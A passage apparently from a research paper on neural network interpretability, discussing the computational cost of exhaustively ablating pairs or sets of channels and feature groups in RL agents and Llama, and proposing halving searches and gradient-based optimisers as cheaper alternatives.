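Testing every pair soon requires a large amount of computation. Measuring a success rate to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 episodes, so testing all 4,560 pairs of Sokoban channels would take about 4.6 million, compared with about 420,000 in Grant and colleagues' entire study. The 5,281 groups that Shilov and colleagues labelled in Llama form almost 14 million pairs. Exhaustive testing is impossible for larger sets. For example, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 of the 128 channels in the maze agent's layer.

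A search could disable half the groups at once and subdivide only the halves that affect behaviour. This would find many important groups quickly, but it would miss groups whose effects cancel. In one of Ramavarapu and colleagues' CartPole networks, the effects of the two latent groups cancelled, so a search that began by cutting the outputs of both would have missed them.

An optimiser like the adversary of Bushnaq and colleagues could search for harmful combinations directly. It needs gradients, and a simulator or a real robot usually cannot provide gradients of an episode's outcome. But gradients of the policy's action scores are available, so the optimiser could search for combinations that change the policy's moves on recorded observations. Only the combinations that change the moves most would then need to be tested in full episodes.
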